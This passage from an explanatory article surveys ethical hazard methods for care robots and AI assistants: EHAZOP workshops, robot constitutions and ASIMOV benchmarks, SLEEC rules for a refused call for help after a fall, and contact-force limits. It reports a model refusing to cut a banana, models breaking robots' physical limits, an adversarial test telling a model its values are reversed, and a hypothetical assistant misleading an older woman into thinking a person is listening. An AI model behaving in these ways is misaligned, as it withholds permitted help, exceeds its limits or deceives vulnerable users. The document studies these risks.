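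This time the assessors found hazards outside the toy. Purrble might upset relationships at home, or classmates might see it as a sign of mental illness and bully its owner. The researchers say that BS 8611 alone would not easily have revealed such risks and credit their mixed expertise. That is plausible, but any assessors would probably raise more questions about relationships when assessing a toy designed for emotional support than an imaginary bear.

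They could not settle on one grade for disrupted relationships and entered low, medium and high, because the risk depends so much on the family. They also left out a hazard they had listed for RoboTed under "deception", that a child believes the toy has feelings, although Purrble works by seeming anxious. Purrble's developers knew the toy best, but they may also have found it hardest to see its central feature as a hazard, and an outside assessor could have asked whether it was one.

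### EHAZOP and the people in the room

BS 8611 lists hazards but does not include a procedure for finding them. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire and Queen's University Belfast adapted HAZOP for this purpose and presented ethical HAZOP (EHAZOP) as a proof of concept in 2024. *X-HAZOP* (2025), by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, combines EHAZOP with a method for writing accessible descriptions of a robot, so that people without technical training can join the analysis.

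EHAZOP has eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to what the robot does, how it looks and how much it decides for itself. A typical question is "What if this function were provided earlier than the user expects?" Analysts use SHARD, the method behind the MammoBot analysis, to find departures from the correct service, whereas they use EHAZOP to find departures from the user's expectations, so EHAZOP is better suited to misunderstandings. According to the project's website, *Stories and Computing*, EHAZOP also works for AI without a body, so analysts could use it on the speaking assistant.

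The team held two EHAZOP workshops:

| | First workshop | Second workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five university researchers, with backgrounds from architecture to robotics | Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 |
| Place | The university's Robot House | A girls' school in Hatfield |
| Robot | ARI, a humanoid with a touchscreen | Pepper, a smaller humanoid |

Both groups considered the same three functions. The robot reminds the user to take medication, offers a video call with a relative when it detects loneliness, and suggests stretching after a long period without movement. All three would suit the 84-year-old woman.

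The published list has 16 hazards. Some are familiar, such as loss of privacy and a user forgetting that she agreed to the monitoring. Another is that the user believes the robot is monitoring her when it is not. Under BS 8611 this counts as deception, but it is also a failure to protect her and could be fatal if she falls.

Menon and colleagues identify three hazards that BS 8611 does not contain:

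- Erosion of confidence: a user whom the robot keeps telling that she is lonely starts to doubt her own feelings.
- Cultural flattening: a user who values stillness comes to think she ought to be moving and loses touch with her own culture.
- Lack of associative control: a user's associations with seeing people change, because the robot presents company as a remedy for boredom rather than as something that makes a good day better.

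A safety engineer would be unlikely to find any of these hazards by checking whether the robot's functions work. When the robot offers a lonely woman a call to her daughter, it is working as designed, and any harm would come from the offer being repeated over months.

Both groups noticed that the robot's prompts might not respect different cultures, but the pupils noticed this more quickly. Menon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the groups' demographics and suggest investigating further. There was only one group of each kind, so the effect of who took part cannot be separated from the effects of the robot, the setting or the session length. The published list also combines the hazards from both workshops, so readers cannot see which ones only the pupils found.

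Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Since 75% of 13 is not a whole number, at most 12 pupils answered, and at most nine of them thought this. The figure is also only their opinion of the method. A better test would give one group the guide words, ask a similar group to search without them, and compare the hazards each group found.

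The writing method has had less testing as part of a safety analysis. Two groups of five writers in Belfast used it to improve their fiction, and most found it helpful. The team has not yet run the whole process, in which the improved descriptions would help users find hazards in a robot.

Neither EHAZOP group included older people with dementia or their carers, even though the functions are typical of elder care. Participants also ran short of time and covered only some of the guide words and functions. Even so, the workshops show that a few hours with non-specialists can add concerns to a published standard's list, though not how often any of those concerns leads to harm. The published list has no column for likelihood, severity or mitigation, and the team did not test how changing a robot affected its users.

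### When she believes the assistant is a person

The method can identify ethical hazards in the household example. The assistant reminds the woman about her tablets and chats with her every evening in a warm human voice. Applying the guide word "different" raises the possibility that the assistant is different from what she thinks it is, and she may believe she is talking to a kind neighbour.

| Step | Entry | Possible source of a number |
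|---|---|---|
| Ethical hazard | A human-sounding voice that talks as if it had feelings | A count of such phrases in test conversations |
| Hazardous situation | She believes a person is listening and could come round | A trial that asks users who is speaking |
| Physical harm | After a fall, she asks the "neighbour" to come and waits on the floor | Records of falls and calls for help |
| Psychological harm | She is humiliated when her grandson explains, or she loses touch with real neighbours | No agreed scale |

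Researchers could collect the data for a first estimate of the risk, which this example illustrates with invented figures. Suppose 12 of 40 users in a trial, or 30%, believe that a person is speaking. With so few users, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Suppose also that each user has one fall a year from which she cannot get up, that users with this belief ask the voice to come and get no other help in one in ten of these falls, and that the wait causes serious harm one time in five. The yearly risk of serious harm is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006 per user, or six people a year in 1,000 homes.

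The estimate of psychological harm, by contrast, depends on how the harm is defined. If deception is itself the harm, as the examples in BS 8611 suggest, then all 300 believers in those 1,000 homes have been harmed. If the harm is distress on learning the truth, and one believer in 20 experiences it, the number is 15.

Severity is even harder to estimate. The risk graph for the robot's brake depends on whether an injury normally heals. The woman's humiliation might pass in an afternoon, or she might forget the conversation and remain uneasy without knowing why. She might also have enjoyed the neighbour's company for months. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, and that the risk may vary with culture. Without a severity estimate, the designer can't calculate the risk, compare it with a limit or say how much a mitigation has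 reduced it.

The designer can still choose mitigations in the usual order. For safe design, the designer would give the assistant an obviously synthetic voice and no human name, and prevent it from saying things like "I missed you". As a safeguard, whenever she asked it to come round, the assistant would answer that it is a machine and cannot visit and, if she might need help, would ring her daughter. In the information for use, the designer would tell her daughter to watch for signs of the belief.

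Researchers could check these measures in three ways, each harder than the last. If the assistant never claimed to be human in 300 scripted conversations, they could be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1 in 100, as with the 300 test falls. To find out whether the changes reduce the false belief, they would need a trial. It would take about 120 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 15% in the share who hold the belief. To find out whether users are better off, researchers would first have to choose a measure of wellbeing and justify that choice.

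The safeguard also needs its own analysis, because a woman who forgets each correction may hear every evening, as if for the first time, that her neighbour does not exist. Carers and people with early dementia could suggest gentler wording in a workshop, but only a trial could show whether that wording upsets people less.

### Ethics requirements from STPA

STPA avoids some of this difficulty because it produces constraints without needing a probability for each hazard. Zhou and Chen (2025) adapt it to ethics in *E-LENS*. They start with "ethical losses", such as a loss of transparency, then identify ethical hazards and the "unethical AI actions" that could cause them. They use the possible causes of each action to derive constraints, design recommendations and finally requirements, each with a method of verification.

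Their worked example concerns explanations of an AI system's decisions. The unethical action is giving a wrong explanation, perhaps because the system uses an unsuitable method, and the constraint is that the system must not do this. One resulting requirement is to display the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what drove the decision. An algorithm can evaluate faithfulness.

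Each requirement can be traced to a loss, but the constraint weakens along the chain. A system could display a very low faithfulness score next to a wrong explanation and still meet that requirement. The example is also easier to audit than most ethical hazards, because its losses are missing documents and poor explanations, which an auditor can find by inspecting the system. Humiliation and loneliness occur in a person's life, so an auditor inspecting the software will not see them.

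Zhou and Chen's case study is a system that shortlists job applicants, so it offers no direct evidence about care. For the speaking assistant, analysts could count it as an ethical loss if the woman no longer understands who is talking to her. They would identify two unethical actions by the assistant, promising to visit her and failing to correct her when she invites it to tea. Each leads to a rule that a tester can check with scripted conversations. The analysis would not show which rule matters more to her.

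The choice of stakeholders could also leave out the mother. Zhou and Chen identify seven groups, including suppliers, regulators, experts who validate the ethics, and users who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, but they have no separate group for people the system makes decisions about, such as the job applicants. If analysts used the same list for the fall sensors, the daughter who reads the app would be the user. Her mother would belong to the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom.

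## How conflicting obligations are settled

A measure that protects a vulnerable person from one danger can expose her to another. If the robot makes a protective stop while holding the 84-year-old woman, it can drop her. A camera that detects her falls also captures her undressing. A lock on the front door keeps her from wandering into the road at night, but it also confines her to her flat.

Under the standards, the designer handles conflicting obligations by applying the hazard method again. The designer checks the new measure for hazards, compares the risks with and without it, and looks for a design that avoids both dangers. For a medical device, the designer weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit only as a last resort.

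### Comparing injuries, and what the comparison leaves out

Weighing likelihood against severity works well when each option risks an injury. Suppose the robot is halfway through lifting the woman when a sensor detects that her fingers may be caught in the arm. If the robot stops immediately, she loses her balance one time in 50 and could break her hip. If it first lowers her back into the chair, which takes two more seconds, it bruises her fingers one time in five. (The figures in this and later examples are invented.) The bruise is more likely but much less serious, so most designers would have the robot lower her first. The chair may have moved, so the robot should check that it is still there before lowering her. The choice is fairly easy because a broken hip and a bruised finger can be compared on the same scale of severity.

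Whether to lock the door is harder to settle. Suppose the woman goes out at night twice a year and one outing in 100 ends in serious injury, a yearly risk of 1 in 50. With the door locked, the main danger is being trapped in a fire, with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. An alarm that wakes her daughter might reduce the risk from wandering to 1 in 200, which is still ten times the risk with the lock. Linking the lock to the smoke alarm, so that it releases in a fire, would widen the gap. The comparison therefore favours locking her in, because it leaves out the harm of being unable to leave her own home. The law may forbid the lock, but that limit is not part of the comparison.

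The bathroom camera raises the same problem. On the earlier figures, fall sensors that miss 1 fall in 20 and have no backup timer leave ten women in 1,000 seriously harmed each year. A camera that missed only 1 fall in 100 would reduce that to two, but it would film all 1,000 women undressing every day. ISO 14971 deals mainly with health, so the filming counts for little when risks are weighed against benefits. The draft European standard for AI risk management could count the filming as harm, but it would still provide no way to weigh that harm against the injuries prevented.

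There may be no reduction in injuries large enough to justify filming a woman who refuses the camera. Consent is usually a condition, and a lower injury rate does not meet it. Each person also consents only for herself, whereas a manufacturer weighs benefit and risk once, before the sale, for everyone who might use the product. Even if 900 of 1,000 women would accept the camera, that gives no permission to film the other 100.

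Good design can reduce the conflict. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes research in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and thought the robot should respect a request to stop filming. The caregivers saw watching as part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity and autonomy. The findings led to software that analyses joint movement in the images, so the robot does not have to store the camera data. This is safe design under the three-step method, and it removes the danger of leaked pictures. Someone who does not want any camera in the bathroom would still have reason to object.

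### Robot constitutions

Another approach is to give the machine rules for choosing. Asimov's laws are the best-known example, but engineers had no practical way to make a robot follow rules written in English until the recent development of language models. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind put a list of rules, called a constitution, at the start of the model's instructions. The model then checks whether a proposed action would violate the rules.

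The researchers generated most of their constitutions from examples of danger. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices and had one model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change, and the first model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Software then merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists.

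They also developed a way to amend rules automatically. A model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For example, a robot that strictly obeyed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. Under the amended law, the robot should minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from these scenes, American hospital injury reports, and ethical dilemmas. Human raters judged whether 1,140 instructions in the validation set were undesirable, and a constitution's score is how often the model agreed with them. In an adversarial test, the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. All scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

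| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two-line "Good Person" constitution, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of two tests. In normal use, the long constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and that comparison is inexact because the model without rules was asked a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The long constitution helped more in the adversarial test, where the model had been told to reverse its idea of goodness. A short appeal to goodness did best in the normal test but much worse in the adversarial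 one. Amendment did not always help, since Asimov's laws scored lower after ten rounds than before.

These scores don't show that a constitution can settle conflicts between its own rules. Sermanet and colleagues tried to keep out new rules that would introduce ethical conflicts, but they leave detecting and resolving the remaining conflicts to future work. In a live demonstration, the model forbade cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile objects. The researchers conclude that a constitution needs common sense to interpret it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hard cases to the model's unwritten judgement.

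### What the model has to perceive

Any rule for settling conflicts depends on facts, such as how badly someone is hurt and whether an action will help. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can judge such facts using ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenes based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits.

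The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenes. They did worse at judging the effects of actions, with top scores of 74% for how an action would affect the danger and 66% for how severe an injury would be likely afterwards. Two of the three models were also much less accurate when they watched a video instead of reading a description. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. In the test of physical limits, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, for example by choosing an object that the robot could not safely hold.

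Those weaknesses matter for these conflicts because an assistant choosing between calling the daughter and respecting a refusal has to estimate what will happen after each. The models scored 66% on a similar task.

The models have since improved. In October, *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six newer models on four unsafe instructions. When told to mutilate a human-shaped object, four of the models refused in most trials. But refusing a plainly bad order is easier than choosing between two reasonable obligations.

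Google DeepMind has also moved towards testing what a model does when it controls a robot, with ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) introduced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, triggers protective stops, holds back tasks that the robot probably cannot do, and asks a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Asking for help is a sensible way to settle many conflicts, unless the user has refused to let the system contact a human.

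A rule can also suit one setting and not another. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's latest planning model for robots halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. That would be right in a warehouse, but a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to work within arm's reach. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare.

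### SLEEC rules

A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule states what a machine should do by default and then lists the exceptions. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. In one of their examples, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed, in which case it should explain why it will not. But if she is highly distressed, it should open them even if she is undressed.

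Each "unless" settles one conflict in one situation. Privacy takes priority over obedience while she is undressed, and her wellbeing takes priority over privacy when she is very upset. This ranking applies only to this rule, so the team can rank wellbeing and privacy differently in a rule about visitors.

To write such rules, a team starts from broad principles such as autonomy and privacy and works out how they apply to what the robot can sense and do. The members draft a default rule, then look for cases where following it would be wrong. A lawyer might raise consent, a nurse might raise pain, and a user might object to being seen in her nightdress. Each objection the team accepts becomes an exception, and the team then looks for exceptions to that exception. This resembles the automatic amendment of robot constitutions, except that people propose the cases and the resulting rules keep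 a fixed form.

Each rule has a fixed form, with a trigger, a response and, where needed, conditions and a time limit, so a program can search for a sequence of events that obeys every rule at once. The rules conflict if a situation can arise in which no such sequence exists. A rule is redundant if removing it never changes which sequences are allowed.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool that checks rules for conflicts, redundancy, excessive restrictions and harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent. Teams of lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, engineers and others used it in nine case studies, which ranged from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. They found 62 problems in 233 rules, or about one for every four rules, although the people who wrote the rules were trying to be careful.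 Such mistakes are therefore common, and software can find them, but this result is not evidence that a robot following the corrected rules treats people better.

### The refused call for help

Suppose the woman falls in her bathroom at ten in the evening. When the speaking assistant asks whether she is hurt, she says, "Don't you dare call anyone." She may be bruised and determined not to wake her daughter, or she may have broken her hip without realising it.

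The hazard method compares the injuries that each choice leads to. Suppose that, in 1,000 homes with one such refusal a year, 50 women are seriously harmed if the assistant respects the refusal, because nobody comes until morning, and ten if it calls anyway. Under this method, the assistant should call. The woman's anger counts only if it leads to an injury, for example because she unplugs the system after an unwanted call. On the figures used earlier, a home without sensors has a yearly risk of serious harm of about 1 in 5, so if about 200 of the 1,000 women unplugged the system, the resulting injuries would cancel out the 40 prevented by the calls within a year. If all the women put up with the calls, their wish to be left alone would not affect the result.

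Ranked rules settle conflicts between obligations quickly. Suppose a woman has fallen and orders her AI assistant not to call for help. Under Asimov's laws, the ban on harm through inaction overrides her order, so the assistant calls. If the maker ranked obedience first, the assistant would leave her on the floor all night. Neither ranking takes into account how badly she is hurt or how long she has been there.

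The result is harder to predict with a constitution. One generated list in the paper by Sermanet and colleagues includes rules to seek assistance without hesitation if a situation becomes unsafe and to obtain consent before performing any action. If the assistant calls for help after she refuses, it breaks the consent rule, and if it doesn't call, it arguably breaks the assistance rule. The list puts human safety first, which might lead the model to call, but it also has a rule against causing distress. The model may decide differently if she words her refusal differently. A tester could try 300 versions of the conversation, but the results would show only what the model tends to do, not what the maker intended.

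A SLEEC rule for the same evening could look like this, with each exception overriding the rows above it:

| Situation | What the assistant does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| She has fallen | Asks whether she is hurt and calls her daughter | 2 minutes |
| Unless she is conscious and refuses the call | Waits, asks again every five minutes, and offers to ring a neighbour instead | Calls her daughter after 20 minutes if she is still on the floor |
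| Unless she cannot say where she is or what happened | Calls her daughter and tells her that it is doing so | 1 minute |
| Unless she reports a blow to the head, heavy bleeding or severe pain, or stops answering | Calls an ambulance and tells her that it is doing so | At once |

Harm from lying on the floor usually develops over hours, so the assistant can respect her refusal for 20 minutes at fairly small risk. In that time she might get up, change her mind or accept the neighbour's help. "Don't call anyone" may also mean "don't wake my daughter", in which case the neighbour's help resolves the conflict. The wait is still a compromise, because after 20 minutes the assistant overrides a woman who may understand her situation perfectly well.

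The hazard analysis of the fall alarm had already produced a different rule for this household, which requires the hub to ring her daughter three minutes after a fall unless the sensors have registered her walking. A checking tool would report that the two rules conflict. If she refuses after one minute and stays on the floor, one rule requires a call by minute three and the other forbids it until minute 20. The tool would also mark as redundant a third rule requiring a call after 40 minutes on the floor, since the assistant would already have called. It cannot determine whether three minutes or 20 is better.

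### Doubt about her capacity to decide

Her refusal still counts, although her dementia makes it harder to interpret. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she cannot, and an unwise decision does not prove that she lacks capacity. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Capacity can differ between decisions and between times of day, so she may be able to decide about a phone call at noon but not at ten at night after a blow to the head.

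An assistant cannot carry out that assessment by asking two questions. The third row of the rule uses them as a rough substitute, which will sometimes be wrong in both directions. Suppose 30 of every 100 refusals come from women who cannot weigh the danger at that moment, and the questions identify 70% of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. The assistant would then correctly override 21 refusals, wrongly override seven and wrongly respect nine. The 20-minute limit protects those nine women because it applies without a judgment of their capacity.

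The woman herself, asked on an ordinary day, is a better source of information. Her daughter or a nurse could ask what she would want after a fall, whom the assistant should ring first and how long it should wait. The maker could let her choose a limit within a safe range and review it with her every few months. She may feel differently when she is lying on the bathroom floor, but the assistant would be following her own decision about emergencies instead of a stranger's.

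### What older people, relatives and staff say

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a related refusal in a Swiss nursing home. Their proposed robot would remind residents about therapy, guide them to the session and hand them over to the therapist. The researchers held interviews and two focus groups with a total of 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

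All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should have the final decision, but they disagreed about what the robot should do before accepting a refusal. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first, because therapy is good for them. Therapists also wanted to know when someone refused. Residents associated respect with having their decisions accepted. Two relatives had a different idea of respect, and one of them wanted the robot to be polite but to "demonstrate some authority".

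Residents and caregivers disagreed more sharply about residents walking back alone. Some residents preferred to, one because they did not want to burden the robot. Caregivers worried about falls and about losing track of people, and one said that safety came first. One resident expected the robot to keep conversations private, but caregivers made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition.

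Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should try to negotiate with a resident who wants to walk back alone, then accept the decision and notify the staff. That may be a good compromise in a nursing home, where a nurse can watch the corridor. It doesn't work for the woman on the bathroom floor, because she has refused to let the assistant notify anyone. They also suggest that the robot ask for a resident's consent before telling staff that she is unwell. If the assistant asked the woman for consent after her fall, she would refuse, and the conflict would remain unresolved.

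In an international focus-group study by Draper and Sorell, which Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, older people, family carers and professional carers considered conflicts between values and gave priority to autonomy except where safety was at risk. This supports the general form of the SLEEC rule, which respects her refusal unless there is danger, but it doesn't establish how much danger justifies an exception. In the study by Kim and colleagues, caregivers and medical staff disagreed about the bathroom camera but reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's medication reminders, so agreement in one case doesn't reliably predict agreement in another.

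The evidence is also limited. Five residents of one nursing home cannot represent older people in general, and missing a therapy session is much less dangerous than lying on the floor after a fall. People may answer differently when they imagine a fall than when they have had one.

### Whose interest comes first

A critic could object that all three approaches contain a hidden choice about whose interest comes first. In the hazard method, that choice is made in the list of harms and the limit for acceptable risk. The three-minute rule, which looked like an ordinary safety constraint, put the daughter's knowledge of the fall ahead of the woman's wish for privacy without anyone having to discuss it.

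With a constitution, the choice between conflicting obligations depends partly on the rules and partly on which answers count as correct. The ASIMOV benchmark uses human votes to settle differences of opinion. For the written scenes in the second version, five raters answered each question, and Jindal and colleagues removed scenes on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes sense when testing whether models can recognise danger, because an ambiguous question has no reliable answer. But the removed scenes probably included cases in which reasonable people would put different interests first, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles such cases.

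A SLEEC rule contains the same kind of choice. Someone made calling the default and her refusal the exception. A rule that respected her wishes by default, with exceptions for danger, could behave identically in every case the team foresaw, but in a case they had not foreseen, only the original rule would call. The result also depends on who took part, and a team of relatives and nurses might never propose the 20-minute wait.

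In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and found no neutral method for settling conflicts between ethical claims or between groups of people, which they list as "unsettled questions". They did not weigh the arguments, because there is no accepted procedure for doing so, and they expect decision-makers to apply the arguments to their own circumstances.

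The best reply to the critic is that written exceptions at least let other people see the choice. The daughter can read "20 minutes" and argue for ten. A regulator can ask why the maker chose that number, and an investigator can check after an accident whether the assistant kept to it. None of them could do this with a preference spread through a language model's training, and they would struggle to with a severity scale in a confidential risk file.

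The reply has limits because a rule such as "unless she is confused" depends on the program's threshold for confusion, which can shift the balance between her refusal and her safety without anyone noticing. The maker would need to publish how often the program wrongly overrides someone and how often it misses an emergency. The woman and her daughter would also need to see the rule before the first fall, in words they both understand.

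## Laboratory tests of robot contact and of robots run by AI models

Written rules can specify when an assistant should call for help, but the limit on how hard a robot may press on someone's arm has to come from measurements on people. The 84-year-old woman's robot touches her every time it helps her out of a chair, yet the existing limits are based on studies of healthy adults of working age.

### How researchers set contact limits

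ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives contact limits for 29 places on the body. The limits are based on the onset of pain because researchers can cause volunteers slight pain but can't injure them to measure how much force an injury takes. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines the pain threshold as the point where a growing sense of pressure first becomes painful.

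The University of Mainz measured these pain thresholds in 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A machine pressed a small probe against each body site with steadily increasing force. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports large differences between people. In the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg of flour. The most sensitive tenth felt pain by 9 newtons, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, with the most sensitive tenth feeling pain by 35 and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 or more.

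ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile of such pain thresholds, so a robot pressing at the limit would cause slight pain in about three out of four people. The limits are meant to prevent injury, and the Mainz results suggest that they do so for healthy people. The researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people but cautions that they do not readily apply to sick people.

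Most of the other limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional because ISO had no complete set of verified figures when it published the document, according to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their team at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran three further studies between 2015 and 2019. To test clamping, an operator turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's body. To test impacts, the team swung a weighted pendulum at the volunteer a little faster each time, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. Physicians screened out people whose health problems might put them at risk or distort the results. They also ruled out tests on the neck, where pressure on the nerves could make a volunteer pass out and fall.

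A robot has to meet two limits at each body site, one for pressure and one for total force. It reaches the pressure limit first when the contact area is small, and the force limit first when the area is large enough. If the limits were 100 newtons per square centimetre and 150 newtons (both invented), an edge touching 0.5 square centimetres of skin could press with at most 50 newtons. A pad touching 10 square centimetres could press with 150 newtons, the force limit. Rounding and padding the edge to that size would triple the permitted force.

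### From the factory to an 84-year-old

In February 2025, ISO moved most of the requirements in ISO/TS 15066 into its main standard for industrial robots. Revising the standard took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) puts the limits for clamping and impact in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults. The companion part, on the robots themselves, excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots and household products from its scope.

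The maker of the woman's robot may still borrow the figures, but would have to decide how far to lower them. The Mainz researchers found that age played only a minor role, but this may not justify leaving the figures unchanged, because their oldest volunteer was 66 and the finding concerns when pain begins, not when skin tears or a bone breaks. A later study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, recruited adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, a past stroke or several other chronic diseases. Many 84-year-olds have at least one of these conditions. Neither study provides a figure for the woman or for a visiting grandchild.

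Pain may also be a poor warning of injury in someone like her. The Mainz volunteers nearly always felt pain before any visible damage appeared, but a person with fragile skin or on blood-thinning medicine might bruise first, and someone with nerve damage from diabetes might feel nothing. This is an inference, since the studies excluded such people. The clamping device measured force only along its rod, so it did not measure the sideways drag that can tear thin skin. In the Fraunhofer tests, the rod sprang back as soon as the volunteer moved a switch, but the woman has no such switch and may not be able to say what hurts.

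Without better data, the maker could apply a safety factor, such as halving the force limit. If body tissue behaves roughly like a spring, the peak force of a collision rises in proportion to speed, so the robot would have to move at half the speed. Slowing from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second, for example, would lengthen a six-metre trip across the flat from 12 seconds to 24, which few users would mind.

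Lifting is different because the robot can't halve the force needed to support her. If she weighs 60 kg and the robot bears half her weight, it has to push with about 290 newtons. Over 200 square centimetres of padding, that averages about 1.5 newtons per square centimetre, far below the pressures that hurt the Mainz volunteers. If she slips and the same load rests on a two-square-centimetre edge, the pressure rises to nearly 150 newtons per square centimetre. The shape of the support, and whether she can slide off it, may therefore matter more than the exact limit.

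### PROPELLING and the exoskeleton

Researchers in the European project PROPELLING tested a robot on volunteers to look for dangers that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 misses. *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2023) describes two weeks of trials at a hospital in Madrid with the Exo-H3, a motorised exoskeleton that straps to the legs and trunk.

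Three volunteers took part in the first week: a woman aged 18 to 35, a man aged 45 to 60, and a man in his early seventies who had used a wheelchair for about eight years after a problem with blood flow to his brain. The researchers wanted to know whether the standard should list fear of falling as a hazard. They also asked where the red stop buttons should go, and whether a button out of the user's reach would cause stress. Under the protocol, volunteers were to walk on a treadmill for about six minutes while instruments recorded their heart rate, breathing and sweating.

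The woman's calculated stress level reached the maximum soon after she started. Before the test she said she was not afraid of falling in the device, but afterwards she said she was. The device pressed on her hips even at its widest setting and made a shrieking noise as she walked. The older man could not use the crutches that go with the exoskeleton because half his body was paralysed. He tried one step, could not follow the exoskeleton's fixed walking pattern, and did the rest of the test standing still.

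For the second week, the researchers recruited 16 people, eight male and eight female, mostly students and researchers. Three could not take part because the exoskeleton did not fit. One man was too large for it, one woman was slight enough to slip through it, and a non-binary participant's trunk was too short for the device to close over the chest. The other 13 stood up, sat down and walked on slopes while the team triggered protective stops from a tablet. They knew a stop was coming but not when. Afterwards, six said they felt no risk of falling and four were unsure. Six said a stop while sitting down or standing up would concern them, and seven said a stop in a public place would.

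A robot stopping while someone is standing up is very close to the danger in the woman's flat, where the robot might halt with her weight on its arm. But the 13 participants were healthy, and technical staff stood by. The first-week volunteer who most resembled her could not complete the tests, partly because the laboratory lacked equipment to keep him safe. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch acknowledge that these problems with fit and health kept them from reaching their goals on fear of falling and protective stops. The project therefore does not show where the button should go.

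The trials are good evidence that some problems exist, but they had too few volunteers to show reliably how common those problems are. One person whom an "adjustable" exoskeleton cannot fit shows that adjustment does not solve everything. But three out of 16 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 45%, and students at a robotics project are not a random sample. The evidence that women find exoskeletons more stressful is even weaker. It comes mainly from comparing one woman with one man, who also differed in age and build, and her device fitted badly.

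The reading of the standard is more reliable, since it does not depend on the number of volunteers. ISO 13482 tells designers to consider the typical body sizes of intended users but gives no specific requirements for sex, age or health. Its hazards from instability while travelling do not apply to leg exoskeletons, although losing one's balance in one is an obvious danger. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch propose adding hazards for particular groups, designing for women's anatomy, and listing in the handbook who can safely use the robot. Under the three-step method, the handbook list should come last, since it would have warned the woman with sore hips but not made the device fit her.

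### Early tests of robots directed by language models

A robot can stay within every contact limit and still do something dangerous, such as taking away a person's walking frame. As more robots take their instructions through language models, researchers have begun to test which tasks the models will accept.

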